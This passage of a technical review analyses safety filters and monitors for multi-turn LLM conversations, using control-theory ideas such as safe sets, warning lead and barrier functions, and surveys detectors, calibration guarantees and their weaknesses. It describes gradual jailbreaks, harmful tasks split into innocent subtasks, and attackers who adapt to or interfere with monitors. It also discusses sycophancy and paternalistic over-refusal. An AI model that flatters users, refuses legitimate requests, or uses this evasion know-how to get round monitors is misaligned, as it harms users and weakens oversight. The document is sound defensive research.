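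Reducing π can make a model worse at emotional support. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed models to put accuracy first, the rate of sycophantic failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But in separate emotional-support scenarios, Gemini's rate of ignoring or distorting what users had shared rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, a problem the researchers call the paternalism trap. A prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth avoided this problem in all four models tested and still cut sycophancy by about half or more, although the researchers had tuned that prompt on their own scoring rules.

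Their rules also require a model to leave personal decisions to the user, even when it advises firmly. Anthropic's stated standard is similar. According to ThePrint, Claude should respect users' autonomy, avoid making them more dependent on it than they want to be, and speak frankly when something seems wrong. A model can meet such a standard without changing the user's mind, but a controller built to correct beliefs would treat that outcome as an error and apply a stronger correction.

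Mehta and colleagues warn that methods like theirs for monitoring beliefs could help someone profile vulnerable users or exploit them when they are weakest. They also warn that automatic labels may mistake religious or joking statements for delusions. They consider their labelling unsuitable for diagnosis, screening the public or automatic enforcement.

They also point out that deliberately feeding people's delusions in an experiment would be unethical. Engineers normally learn a system's dynamics by pushing it and recording how it responds, but for the most dangerous part of this loop they have to rely on simulations and records of conversations that have already gone wrong.

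## Where the unsafe region begins

Papers on dialogue safety use "unsafe" for three different things: a harmful reply, a state from which a harmful reply is likely, and a state from which nothing can prevent harm any more. For the car travelling at 20 metres per second, these correspond to hitting the wall, being 60 metres from it with a drowsy driver, and being 39 metres from it, which is too close to stop. The drowsy driver will probably crash, but the brakes could still prevent it, so the car is in its safe set. A state is in the safe set if the driver or the model could still avoid harm by acting as well as possible, even if their usual behaviour makes harm likely.

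In the popcorn conversation, no reply breaks a rule, and a harmful reply is unlikely once the microwave is running. But if the child has put down the phone by then, the assistant can no longer prevent a fire.

Datasets often mix two meanings of "jailbreak". In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) assembled 14,038 test conversations from many sources and kept each dataset's own definition. They point out that some datasets label a conversation a jailbreak if the user attempted one, while others do so only if the model gave in. A conversation in which the model refused everything can therefore have the same label as one in which it complied, although only the second contains a failure.

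### Judges, policies and outcomes

*ADVERSA* looks for harmful replies with a judge model that scores replies from 1 to 5. Judge models can agree closely with human experts when the question is narrow. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three experts gave the same label to 91 of 100 multi-turn jailbreak conversations, and the judge model agreed with them on all 91. But the experts and the judge assessed only whether the final reply fulfilled a goal already known to be harmful. The researchers acknowledge that this may undercount harm spread over several replies. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a test of spoken dialogues, instead instructs raters to consider every turn. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) labels each reply in light of the message before it, because the same framing can support someone with a minor worry and harm someone in a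 crisis.

Human raters who apply a written policy can take more context into account, but they often disagree. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled deliberately borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, and 27.5% of their safe-or-harmful labels differed from those in the original dataset. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that three language models were unanimous more often than three people reading the same policy. Some of the human disagreement was avoidable, since annotators tended to choose one category of harm when several applied. But unanimous models can still be wrong, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

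The best evidence on whole conversations comes from Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. Five psychologists labelled 662 simulated conversations, turn by turn, for signs that the user might harm themselves or others. They agreed well on which conversations contained a risk (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but less on where it began. Among 426 risky conversations that more than one psychologist had flagged, they chose the same starting turn in 61% and turns more than one apart in 25%. In that 25%, a filter that acted one turn before the later label would still act after the earlier one.

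The boundary also depends on how the psychologists' labels are combined. Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as risky if any psychologist flagged it. When they used a majority vote instead, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 84% to 55% for their detector of harm to others, although the detector had not changed.

Clinicians seem to agree better on whether a user is at risk than on what a safe reply would be. In the same study, alpha was only 0.43 for whether the model had responded appropriately. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies to invented mental-health messages. Reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40, and was lowest for suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent but conflicting approaches, which put safety,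 keeping the person engaged, or the person's culture first. Averaging their scores may therefore produce a boundary that none of them would accept. Jafari and colleagues add that an outright refusal can fail to connect a person in crisis with help, so experts may not even agree that refusing, the usual fallback, is safe.

Outcome labels avoid arguments about wording. For a shopping agent, Pandya and colleagues measure how far the cart total is below the user's budget, which anyone can check. But outcomes depend on luck. If the child picks a glass bowl, the popcorn conversation is labeled safe although the advice was the same. Chat logs also seldom show what happened afterwards. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), annotators of conversations with AI companions gave a harm label only if the dialogue linked the user's trouble to the AI. This rule keeps them from blaming a chatbot for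 unrelated misfortunes, but it leaves out any harm the user never mentioned.

### One transcript, two users

Suppose someone asks how to start fasting for 16 hours a day, and the model explains which hours to choose and what to drink. This advice carries little risk for a healthy adult but could be dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder, even though the transcript is identical. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a reply as user-specific unsafe when it is safe for people in general but risky for a particular group. The boundary therefore separates pairs (c, u), where c is the transcript and u is the facts about the user, and a filter that receives only c cannot locate it.

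Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, estimated how often a user's history changes the risk rating of a conversation. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A judge model scored the health replies from 1 to 7, first using only the recent turns and then also using what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. Among 5,657 conversations with such a history, about one in four of those first rated low-risk were rated high-risk when the judge had the history. Only 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones moved the other way. Ratings changed most for fitness advice, which had first looked among the safest. The instructions for the second scoring asked about the user's circumstances, which may itself have made the judge stricter. The study has no data on actual injuries.

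*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment that used invented user profiles and the same scale. Replies rated 5 without a profile were rated 3 for highly vulnerable users and 5 or 6 for users with few vulnerabilities. Adding the details that people said they would disclose did not close the gap. Linking a user's conversations would therefore help only with facts they have already shared.

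Sometimes a reply can make the missing fact less important. A warning that people with a history of eating disorders should not fast without medical advice serves both users, just as "microwave-safe" works whatever bowls the child owns. In control terms, the designer chooses an action that is safe for every u still possible. Such a reply is harder to find when users differ in purpose. With the two people who ask about dangerous combinations of medicines, the facts that help one protect a parent could help the other hurt someone.

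### A model that can always refuse

The argument that follows is original analysis, not a published result. A car's unsafe region is larger than its failure set because the car needs distance to stop. Better brakes shrink the difference. A car that could stop instantly would be safe anywhere short of the wall, so its filter would only have to check that the next movement did not hit the wall.

A language model seems able to avoid harm at any point by refusing. Suppose that only a harmful reply counts as failure, and that a refusal is always available and never harmful. Then from any transcript without a harmful reply, the model can avoid failure for good by refusing every later request. All such transcripts therefore belong to the safe set, and the unsafe region is just the failure set. A filter can check each reply before the user sees it and replace harmful ones with a refusal. Predicting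 at turn three what will happen at turn eight might let the model change the subject more gracefully, but it would not make the conversation safer.

The filter may still have to read the earlier turns, because they can determine whether the proposed reply is harmful, but it does not need to predict later turns. Predicting them improves safety only if refusals can fail or if the harm lies somewhere other than in the next reply.

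Refusals can fail if earlier turns in the conversation have made the model more compliant. The evidence is mixed, since earlier requests in Jordan's tests made some models more compliant and others less. Anthropic's tests with continued conversations suggested that flattery may be harder to stop once it has begun. If a separate program checks the replies and sends a fixed refusal, the conversation cannot weaken that refusal, however compliant the model has become. The refusal becomes vulnerable again if the checker is itself a language model that the same transcript can sway.

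Harmless pieces can also add up to something harmful. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, each split into three to nine subtasks (six on average) meant to look harmless on their own. If a task requires six pieces and the user can get them only from the model, a filter that recognises the whole can prevent the harm by refusing the sixth. A stopping distance arises when the user can find some of the pieces elsewhere. If the last two are on the web, refusing after the fourth reply achieves nothing. The filter must therefore estimate how much of the remainder is freely available. Intervening at the first piece does not solve the problem, because that piece is harmless in most conversations. The scoring in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) accordingly credits an alarm only within a "harm window" and does not count one that comes too early.

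This kind of accumulation is probably rare outside deliberate attacks, and uncommon even among them. About 4% of the 48,339 jailbreak conversations that Hu, Salih and colleagues used for training split a task into innocent-looking questions, although a training set is only a rough guide to what people do.

Damage can also build up in the user or in the world, where a refusal does not undo it. Correcting a false belief, for example, can take many turns. In the worked example on sycophancy, each honest reply reduced the user's log-odds on the false answer by 0.081 on average. A user who is 99% certain of that answer has log-odds of 4.6, so honest replies would need about 57 turns to bring them back to even odds. If the user will act on the belief after ten more turns, honest replies can reduce the log-odds by only about 0.81 before then, and log-odds of 0.81 correspond to 69% certainty. Anyone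 more certain than that will, on average, still favour the false answer when they act. With honest replies as the fallback, the unsafe region therefore begins at about 69% certainty, before anything harmful has happened. Refusing to talk would be a less effective fallback because it leaves the belief unchanged.

Agents that spend money or steer vehicles can also pass a point of no return before any visible failure. In a driving simulation, Pandya and colleagues tested a monitor that had learned only to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. It could not reliably detect danger early enough for a fallback to recover.

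People act on advice, so damage outside the transcript is probably the most common reason to look ahead in ordinary use. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, about 1.7% of all donated conversations were health conversations that the judge rated high-risk from the text alone. But most of these require predicting what the user will do with one reply, not where the conversation will be five turns later. In the popcorn conversation, it would have been enough to foresee, before the last instruction, that the child was about to switch on the microwave. Longer forecasts matter most for beliefs that change slowly and for agents that take many irreversible steps.

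### Distance to the boundary

Knowing that a car is 45 metres from a wall is informative because the car can travel only so far before the next check. If the margin h can fall by at most L between checks, any state with h above L is safe until the next one. Nobody knows a useful L for conversations. The next message can be anything, so a single turn may use up the whole margin.

Changing one word can change whether a prompt is safe. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) includes 57 pairs of prompts about images in which the two prompts differ by exactly one word and have opposite safety labels. A change in the surrounding facts can also change whether an action is safe. In *SameFact* (2026), an agent's unsafe action becomes safe when a record shows that the recipient is authorised, even though the action itself stays the same.

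Embeddings can measure such changes badly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence announcing that funding may be available. Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98, so the opposite claim was closer. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that "When was the polio vaccine developed?" was among the harmless questions closest to harmful prompts in a speech model's embedding space.

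Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested whether closeness to known-safe replies indicates safety. The method averages the embeddings of safe replies and scores any other reply by its similarity to that average. In random pairs of one safe and one unsafe reply from two human-labelled collections, the score ranked the safe reply higher only 46% to 55% of the time, depending on the collection and the embedding, which is close to chance. Scoring replies by their position along the line between the average unsafe reply and the average safe one raised this to between 59% and 74%. Identifying the unsafe direction therefore requires unsafe examples as well as safe ones.

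Vague answers don't reliably keep a conversation out of the unsafe region either. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose. A judge model rated as unsafe 58% of the general, high-level answers, 52% of the direct answers, and 19% of the answers that first turned the request into a safer task.

Uppaal and colleagues also worded each request in five ways, and in 25% of cases the same model gave safe replies to some wordings and unsafe replies to others. Chance may explain some of this, because most of the models generated their replies with some randomness. If a model has a 5% chance of an unsafe reply whatever the wording, its replies to five wordings will include both safe and unsafe ones 23% of the time. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) removed the randomness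 and still found models, mostly older or smaller ones, that accepted one wording of a harmless request and refused another. But their test for a paraphrase was loose, so some of the pairs may have differed in meaning.

Classifiers can be unstable in the same way. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, a model that rates the safety of text, on differently worded refusals. Average safety scores were at least 0.96 out of 1, but rewording changed some individual scores by more than 0.9.

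Newer checkers can do much better. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guard models on whether to block an agent's action, rewording the user's request in six English styles while keeping the action the same. Rewording changed at most 1.4% of any general-purpose model's verdicts, after subtracting random variation. Translating the request had larger effects, especially on small and specialised guards. A good checker can therefore ignore irrelevant changes of wording, but this does not protect against one-word changes that should alter its verdict.

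A score can still serve as a forecast. For example, a score of 0.3 could mean that 2% of conversations with that score turn harmful on the next turn. This estimate holds for users like those in the data, but not for an attacker who picks the next message to defeat the filter.

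## Monitors that read the whole conversation

A safety filter needs a monitor that detects trouble while the fallback can still prevent it. Most defences for language models use per-message classifiers, which score each user message and each reply separately, as Ozmen and Majumdar point out in *PsychoPass* (2026). A trajectory-level monitor instead uses the whole transcript. In the popcorn conversation, only a trajectory-level monitor could connect the cooking instructions with a child who is home alone.

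A monitor that reads the whole conversation may still only recognise harm that is under way, by judging whether the model's next reply is harmful in light of the conversation so far. Forecasting means judging whether a harmful reply is likely in a later turn, while the current one is still harmless. Recognition is enough when a refusal can still prevent the harm, but forecasting matters when the fallback takes longer to work.

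Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, measure the warning time in turns:

lead = (turn of the first harmful reply) − (turn of the first alarm).

If the model would give a harmful reply in turn 6 and the alarm comes in turn 4, the lead is 2. A lead of 0 is still enough to block the reply, because the monitor reads the user's message and raises the alarm before the model answers. With a negative lead, the alarm comes after the user has received the harmful text. The lead means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged every opening message would have the longest possible lead.

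### A model that weighs two readings of the user

*TRACE*, from August 2026, puts the monitor inside the chat model. Before each reply, the model writes an assessment of the conversation, which is hidden from the user. It first lists any signs of manipulation, choosing from 11 kinds. These include flattery that prepares the ground for a later request, claims of professional authority, and a gradual narrowing from a broad subject to harmful details. For each sign, the model has to name the turn where it appears.

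Next, the model makes the strongest case that the user is innocent and the strongest case that the user is attacking, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. The two ratings are independent, so a conversation with strong evidence on both sides can score 7 and 7, and one with little evidence either way can score 3 and 3. A single probability would be 50% in both cases. The model derives an overall score from the two ratings, and that score determines how it replies.

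| Score | The conversation so far | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | Full answer |
| 2 | Sensitive but innocent | Full answer |
| 3 | Heading towards harm, though a helpful answer to the latest message would be harmless | General information, without details that would help an attacker |
| 4 | A disguised request that a helpful answer would have to meet with harmful content | Refusal or a related alternative |
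| 5 | Openly harmful | Refusal or a related alternative |

A score of 4 identifies a present harm, because the next reply would itself be harmful. A score of 3 is closer to a forecast, because it is based on where the conversation is heading. The cautious reply that goes with a score of 3 may be less safe than it sounds, since general answers were no safer than direct ones in Uppaal and colleagues' tests.

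The researchers trained the model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, on 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones, and 600 that were sensitive but innocent. They turned each attack into several training examples, one ending at each user message, so the model learned to assess unfinished conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessments that the model learned to imitate. A second stage of training rewarded accurate scores and replies that matched the scores, and penalised a score one point too low twice as heavily as one a point too high.

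The researchers then ran seven multi-turn attack suites on 120 harmful goals kept out of training. The average attack success rate fell from 74.9% for the original model to 14.5% for the trained one. With the best rival defence, STAIR, which also reasons before replying, the rate was 31.4%, and with the neural barrier function it was 50.6%. The two suites absent from the training data succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time. The same training reduced the average for a different model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0% to 13.8%.

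The training greatly lowers the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but an attacker who keeps trying will still often succeed. In a separate test with single messages, attacks reached 11.7% of the goals within three independent attempts and 38.3% within ten. If each attempt had about a 4% chance of success, the formula for repeated attempts would give 11.7% after three and 34% after ten.

*TRACE* achieves this without refusing more harmless requests. On two sets of sensitive but harmless prompts, the trained model complied fully 93.3% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the original model and 53.1% for STAIR. But both sets consist of single prompts, so they don't include long, innocent conversations that develop as an attack would, such as a nurse's increasingly specific questions about overdoses. A trajectory-level monitor is most likely to go wrong on these conversations.

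The model found at least one suspicious cue in 4% of attack messages at turn 1 and in 85% by turn 7, while the share in harmless conversations stayed near zero. It fully answered 97% of attack messages at turn 1 and declined 76% at turn 7. However, *TRACE* doesn't report how many turns before a harmful reply the model first finds a suspicious cue. Measuring this would require recorded attacks on an undefended model, because a refusal hides when the harmful reply would have come.

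The figures for turn 7 also come mostly from conversations in which the attack has been failing, because at least some of the attack suites stop when they succeed. The model is instructed to treat repeated rewording after refusals as strong evidence of an attack, so its own earlier refusals may explain part of the rise.

The paper acknowledges that an attacker who knows the list of cues could avoid them, or could write messages that interfere with the assessment. The monitor and the chat model are the same program reading the same transcript, so text that influences the chat model may also influence the monitor. The list also limits the kinds of harm the monitor can find. The child in the popcorn conversation isn't manipulating anyone, so the monitor would probably give that conversation a score of 1.

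### A separate classifier for long conversations

The detector that Hu, Salih and colleagues published in June 2026 is separate from the chat model and much smaller, with 278 million parameters in its main component. It works in two stages to save computation. Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, compare every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, which requires about 38 million comparisons in each layer. Processing the messages one at a time requires only about 1.6 million.

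In the first stage, the detector turns each message into a summary of 768 numbers and also keeps a list of numbers for each token. The second stage compares the summaries, taking into account their order and who wrote each message, and can also look up individual tokens in any message. It then outputs the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

The detector reads only the last 24 messages, or 12 turns, and only the first 256 tokens (roughly 190 words) of each, so it can miss evidence near the start of a very long conversation or towards the end of a long reply.

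Hu, Salih and colleagues trained it on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. The others included harmless conversations chosen or written to resemble attacks, with many turns, polite follow-ups, or increasingly complex questions. Without such examples, a detector might learn to flag any long, increasingly detailed conversation as an attack.

On the test conversations, the detector found 92.1% of the jailbreaks and raised a false alarm in 2.8% of the safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, found 78.3%, with false alarms in 5.8%. The researchers also tried replacing the second stage with a plain average of the message summaries. This version found only 75.6% of the jailbreaks and raised more false alarms, so a monitor's performance depends on how it combines the messages, as well as on whether it reads them all. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 may favor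 the detector, because the datasets differ on whether a failed attempt counts as a jailbreak, and a detector trained on similar data can learn those conventions better than an outside model can.

The detector detects attacks but has not been shown to forecast them. It scores a recorded conversation up to the last user message, by which time the transcript may already contain a harmful reply. Hu, Salih and colleagues define an early alarm as the first turn in which the score passes the threshold, but don't report how many turns before the harmful reply the alarm came.

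### What false alarms add up to

In this test, 95.9% of the detector's alarms were correct. That figure depends on the share of conversations that are jailbreaks, which was 41.7% in the test and is likely to be far smaller in an ordinary chat service.

Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are attacks, and that a monitor detects 90% of them and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless conversations. It would flag 90 attacks and 9,999 harmless conversations, so only about 1 in 112 flags would be a real attack. With the detection and false-alarm rates that Hu, Salih and colleagues measured, about 1 in 305 flags would be. For half of the flags to be right, a monitor that detects 90% of attacks could raise a false alarm in only about 1 in 11,000 harmless conversations.

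These rates are per conversation. A monitor that checks every turn has more chances to be wrong. If it raises a false alarm in 1% of turns, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 turns is

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%.

The turns of a real conversation resemble each other, so false alarms will tend to cluster in the same conversations, and the share of conversations falsely flagged will usually be lower than if turns were independent. If the same few conversations set off the monitor in every turn, that share stays at the per-turn rate of 1%. With independent turns, keeping the share at 1% for 20-turn conversations would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per turn.

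How much this matters depends on what happens to flagged conversations. Ending 9,999 harmless conversations to stop 90 attacks would be hard to defend, but sending all 10,089 to a slower and more careful check might be reasonable. If that check also confirmed 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirmed 1% of harmless conversations, 81 attacks and about 100 harmless conversations would remain flagged. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but when one monitor wrongly flags a harmless conversation, another often will too.

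*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs two checks of this kind while the model is writing a reply. The first takes little compute. It compares the model's activations at each token with those typical of harmless and of harmful instructions, averages the result over several tokens, and pauses the reply if the activations stay too close to the harmful pattern for three tokens in a row. In the second check, the model then classifies the request and the text written so far as harmful or harmless. On harmless prompts, adding this check reduced the extra false alarms from 18.4% to 1.0%. The second check ran on about one in 17 ordinary requests, but on nearly half of a set of sensitive ones.

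Across 12 kinds of attack on four small open models, *TrajGuard* prevented about 95% of harmful replies on average. Most of the attacks used a single message, so the result is only weak evidence about gradual jailbreaks. The alarm came 18 to 33 tokens into the reply for most kinds of attack, and about 86 tokens in for the slowest. The monitor therefore gives no warning before the harmful reply begins, and a service that displays text as the model writes it would already have shown the user a sentence or more. The method also requires access to the model's activations. Liu and colleagues leave open whether it would withstand an attacker who knows both the model and the monitor in detail.

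### A threshold with a guarantee

Every monitor described so far needs a threshold, which its designers usually choose by trial and error. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) sets the threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses past cases to guarantee a success rate for new ones. The method works with any score, including a poor one.

The filter's score falls as a conversation looks more like a jailbreak, and the filter ends the conversation when the score drops to the threshold. Suppose a developer wants to stop at least 90% of attacks and has 99 recorded attack conversations, each with its first unsafe reply labeled. For each conversation, the developer notes the lowest score up to and including that reply. Any threshold at or above that score would have stopped the attack in time. The developer sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the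 90th as the threshold.

When a new attack comes from the same source as the other 99, its own lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the filter stops it in time. The argument needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. In general, let γ be the share of attacks to stop, τ the last turn that the filter shows to the user, and τ* the last turn before the first unsafe reply. Then

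P(τ ≤ τ*) ≥ γ.

So the guarantee is that, with probability at least γ, the user sees no unsafe reply in a new attack conversation. Attacks that the model itself refuses throughout also count toward this probability.

This probability averages over both the choice of calibration conversations and new attacks. With one particular set of 99, the true share of attacks stopped would typically differ from 90% by about 3 percentage points. Smaller sets give less reliable thresholds, and with eight or fewer attacks, only a threshold that ends every conversation immediately satisfies a 90% guarantee.

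The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, which depend on how well the score separates attacks from harmless conversations. Zhang and colleagues combine the output of an existing safety classifier with a measure of how unusual a message or reply is, calculated as its average distance from the five most similar ones in a collection of harmless conversations. At thresholds that halted 5% of harmless test conversations, the guarantee reached 97% for filters that read the reply before showing it, when a language model played the attacker. When people wrote the attack messages, the guarantee was at most about 63% with any classifier. The version they selected did better in practice than its guarantee, but 20% of the human-written attacks still got an unsafe reply from a normal model, and 47% did from one instructed to comply.

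*Conf-Guard* doesn't aim for an early alarm, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the average lead. In the version that reads the proposed reply, a lead of 0 is enough to satisfy the guarantee. In one example, a conversation about sports rivalries, their filter intervened at turn 2, while the other classifiers reacted at turn 4 or later, or not at all. But the reply at turn 2 was already labeled "jailbreak", so the lead was 0. That reply described fans setting off fireworks outside a visiting team's hotel and a coach turning off the hot water in the team's changing room. Many people would not call it unsafe, and the guarantee can be no more meaningful than the labels it relies on. However, three human annotators checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 95.5% of them.

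The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means the calibration attacks and the new one would be equally likely to occur in any order. An attacker can change tactics within a conversation, as long as the attackers in the calibration set could too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could meet the condition by hiring randomly chosen teams of testers to attack the model.

Users who adapt to the monitor break this condition. Once the filter is running, an attacker can learn which conversations it ends and change their approach, so the new attacks no longer come from the same source as the calibration set. Recalibrating on these attacks moves the threshold, but attackers can then adapt again. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this kind of adaptation. They calibrated on 10 attack strategies and tested on three others, and the guarantee held in most but not all cases. Those attackers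 used unfamiliar methods but didn't try to evade the filter, so the test was easier than one against adaptive attackers would be.

Even without adaptation, the guarantee covers each conversation and not each user, who can always open another.

### Forecasting a turn ahead

*SafeDream*, from April 2026, comes closest to forecasting as control engineers use the term. Its state is 69 numbers computed from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B as that model reads the conversation. A small neural network predicts the next state from the previous states and the user's message, and a second network converts each state into a risk score between 0 and 1.

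A single risk score is often too weak to justify an alarm, so Yan and colleagues add up the evidence over several turns. Their running total is

G(n) = max(0, G(n−1) + Λ(n) − κ),

where Λ(n) is the log-odds of the risk in turn n and κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. For example, if the usual risk is 5% and a conversation scores 12% in every turn, each turn adds about 0.95. With an alarm threshold of 4, the alarm comes in the fifth turn, although no single turn looked very dangerous. In a harmless conversation, the total keeps falling back towards zero.

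When the total is high but still below the threshold, the monitor simulates eight three-turn continuations with messages from known attacks and eight with harmless messages. It raises the alarm early if the total ends up much higher on average after the attacks. This comparison estimates how vulnerable the model has become, but it is weak evidence of whether the current user intends to attack. It is also less cautious than the worst-case analysis of Bajcsy and Fisac, because an average over eight random attacks can look acceptable even if one particular message would succeed.

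Yan and colleagues tested the monitor on three collections of attack conversations and on harmless conversations about the same topics. They compared it with five classifiers that judge each turn separately and with three methods that retrain the chat model to resist attacks.

| | Average lead, in turns | False alarms in harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| *SafeDream* | 1.06 to 1.20 | 6.6% to 8.0% |
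| Retrained models | 0.23 to 0.55 | 4.2% to 9.4% |
| Per-message classifiers | −0.89 to −0.07 | 11.5% to 23.8% |

*SafeDream* gave the most warning and raised fewer false alarms than the per-message classifiers. But an average lead of about one turn doesn't show how many attacks the monitor caught in time. If half of the alarms came three turns early and half came one turn late, the average would also be one turn, and half of the harmful replies would have reached the user. The benefit of an extra turn also depends on how the system responds to the alarm. *SafeDream* refuses, so an alarm one turn early means refusing a message that the model would have answered harmlessly. A filter that used the extra turn to ask about the user's purpose or correct a misunderstanding could benefit more from the early warning.

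Ozmen and Majumdar found that conversation length can make forecasts of whether an attack will succeed look far better than they are. They generated 7,525 gradual attacks of up to eight turns each on four models, and represented each conversation as a path through embedding space. They then used classifiers to predict whether the attack would succeed from the shape of the path, such as its length and how often it doubled back. The classifiers ranked a successful attack above a failed one 99.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

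Almost all of this accuracy came from counting turns. Successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight, so a short conversation indicated success. When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations of at least six turns and cut them all to six, accuracy fell to between 65% and 70%. About 30% of the attacks that the classifiers then predicted would succeed did so, compared with 22% of all attacks in this group. Even these results may be slightly too favourable, because if an attack succeeded in turn 6, the shortened conversation would still include the harmful reply.

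Predictions from the first two turns alone were weak but still better than chance, while those of a safety classifier that judged the content of the same turns were not. But the data contain only attacks, so classifiers trained on them learned to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, whereas a monitor has to distinguish attackers from everyone else. Conversation length could also distort that comparison, because any score that builds up over turns has more time to rise in a long conversation. A fair test would compare attacks with harmless conversations of the same length.

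## A barrier function that screens user messages

Hu and colleagues first define a safe set and then derive the danger score from it, whereas the monitors described so far start with a score and then need a threshold. Their neural barrier function is the most direct attempt so far to treat a dialogue as a controlled system, with a state, a learned rule for how the state changes, and a theorem about conversations that stay safe. In use, the function only passes on or blocks user messages, while *BarrierSteer* changes the model's reply by acting on activations.

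### A state made from the user's messages

At turn k, a public embedding model turns the user's message into a list of 768 numbers, u(k). The state, x(k), is also a list of 768 numbers. It starts at zero, and a small neural network, f, updates it with each message:

x(k) = f(x(k−1), u(k)).

Another network, g, uses the new state and the message to predict the embedding of the model's reply. Hu and colleagues train f and g together to bring the predicted embeddings as close as possible to those of the real replies. A state that allows good predictions should contain what matters from the earlier messages.

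The update doesn't use the model's actual reply, so in the popcorn conversation the filter would never receive "take a bowl". If two users type the same words, and the model refuses one throughout and helps the other, both conversations have the same state. Hu and colleagues assume that the same messages get consistent replies. But different models answer the same message differently, and they use one set of networks, trained on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, for every model they test.

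A third network predicts how harmful the next reply will be. For its training labels, GPT-4o scored each reply in the recorded conversations from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a failure. The network takes the state before the message, together with the message, and gives a probability for each of the five scores. From these comes the danger score

h(x, u) = P(5) − (the probability of the likeliest score from 1 to 4).

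Here a positive h means danger, the opposite of what it meant in the car example. Suppose the network gives a 45% probability to a score of 5, 50% to a score of 3, and 5% to the rest. Then h is −0.05, so the message counts as safe even though the estimated chance of a harmful reply is 45%.

The training set contains 5,327 conversations generated by four automated methods for jailbreaking GPT-3.5 Turbo. The jailbreak succeeded in 2,254 of them. Because the set has no ordinary conversations, the predictor learned to distinguish the dangerous moments of an attack from the harmless ones, rather than attackers from other users.

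### The barrier and the theorem

The danger score rates one message. To rate a state, Hu and colleagues take the worst message that could come next:

φ(x) = max h(x, u) + η, with the maximum over all u in U.

U is the set of messages that a user might reasonably send at this point in the conversation, and η is a safety margin of zero or more. The state is safe if φ is negative. If the plausible next messages score −0.6, −0.2 and +0.1 and η is zero, φ is 0.1, the highest of the three scores, so the state is unsafe even if this user was about to send the message that scores −0.6.

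This safe set is stricter than the car's. The car is in its safe set if some way of braking would avoid the wall, whereas a conversation is in its safe set only if the unfiltered model would reply safely to every plausible message. Hu and colleagues call the user's message the control input, but in this definition it behaves like a disturbance.

Their theorem says that the conversation stays safe if two inequalities hold at every turn:

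φ(x(k−1)) < 0 and max φ(f(x(k−1), u)) < 0, again with the maximum over U.

In words, no plausible message can draw a harmful reply now, and whichever plausible message arrives, no plausible message can draw one on the next turn either. (U changes as the conversation goes on, so φ does too.)

A standard barrier certificate gives a stronger guarantee, because its inequality holds in every state of the safe set. Here the two inequalities must be checked again at each turn, in the conversation's current state. If they hold at turn 3, they cover only the replies at turns 3 and 4.

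The proof also assumes that the score the predictor rates most likely is always the right one. A negative φ means that for every plausible message, the predictor gives a score of 5 less probability than some lower score. The proof concludes from this that the real reply will be safe. But the reply can be harmful even when the predicted probabilities are perfectly accurate, as the message with a 45% chance of a harmful reply shows.

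### Recorded attacks in place of all possible messages

Nobody can list every message a user might reasonably send, so nobody can compute φ. A corollary to the theorem gets around this by treating the messages in recorded attacks as the worst ones possible. It assumes that each message has the highest danger score available at that point, and that it also does the most to raise the score of the message after it. The maxima then disappear, leaving two numbers to check:

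h(x(k−1), u(k)) < −η and h(x(k), u(k+1)) < −η.

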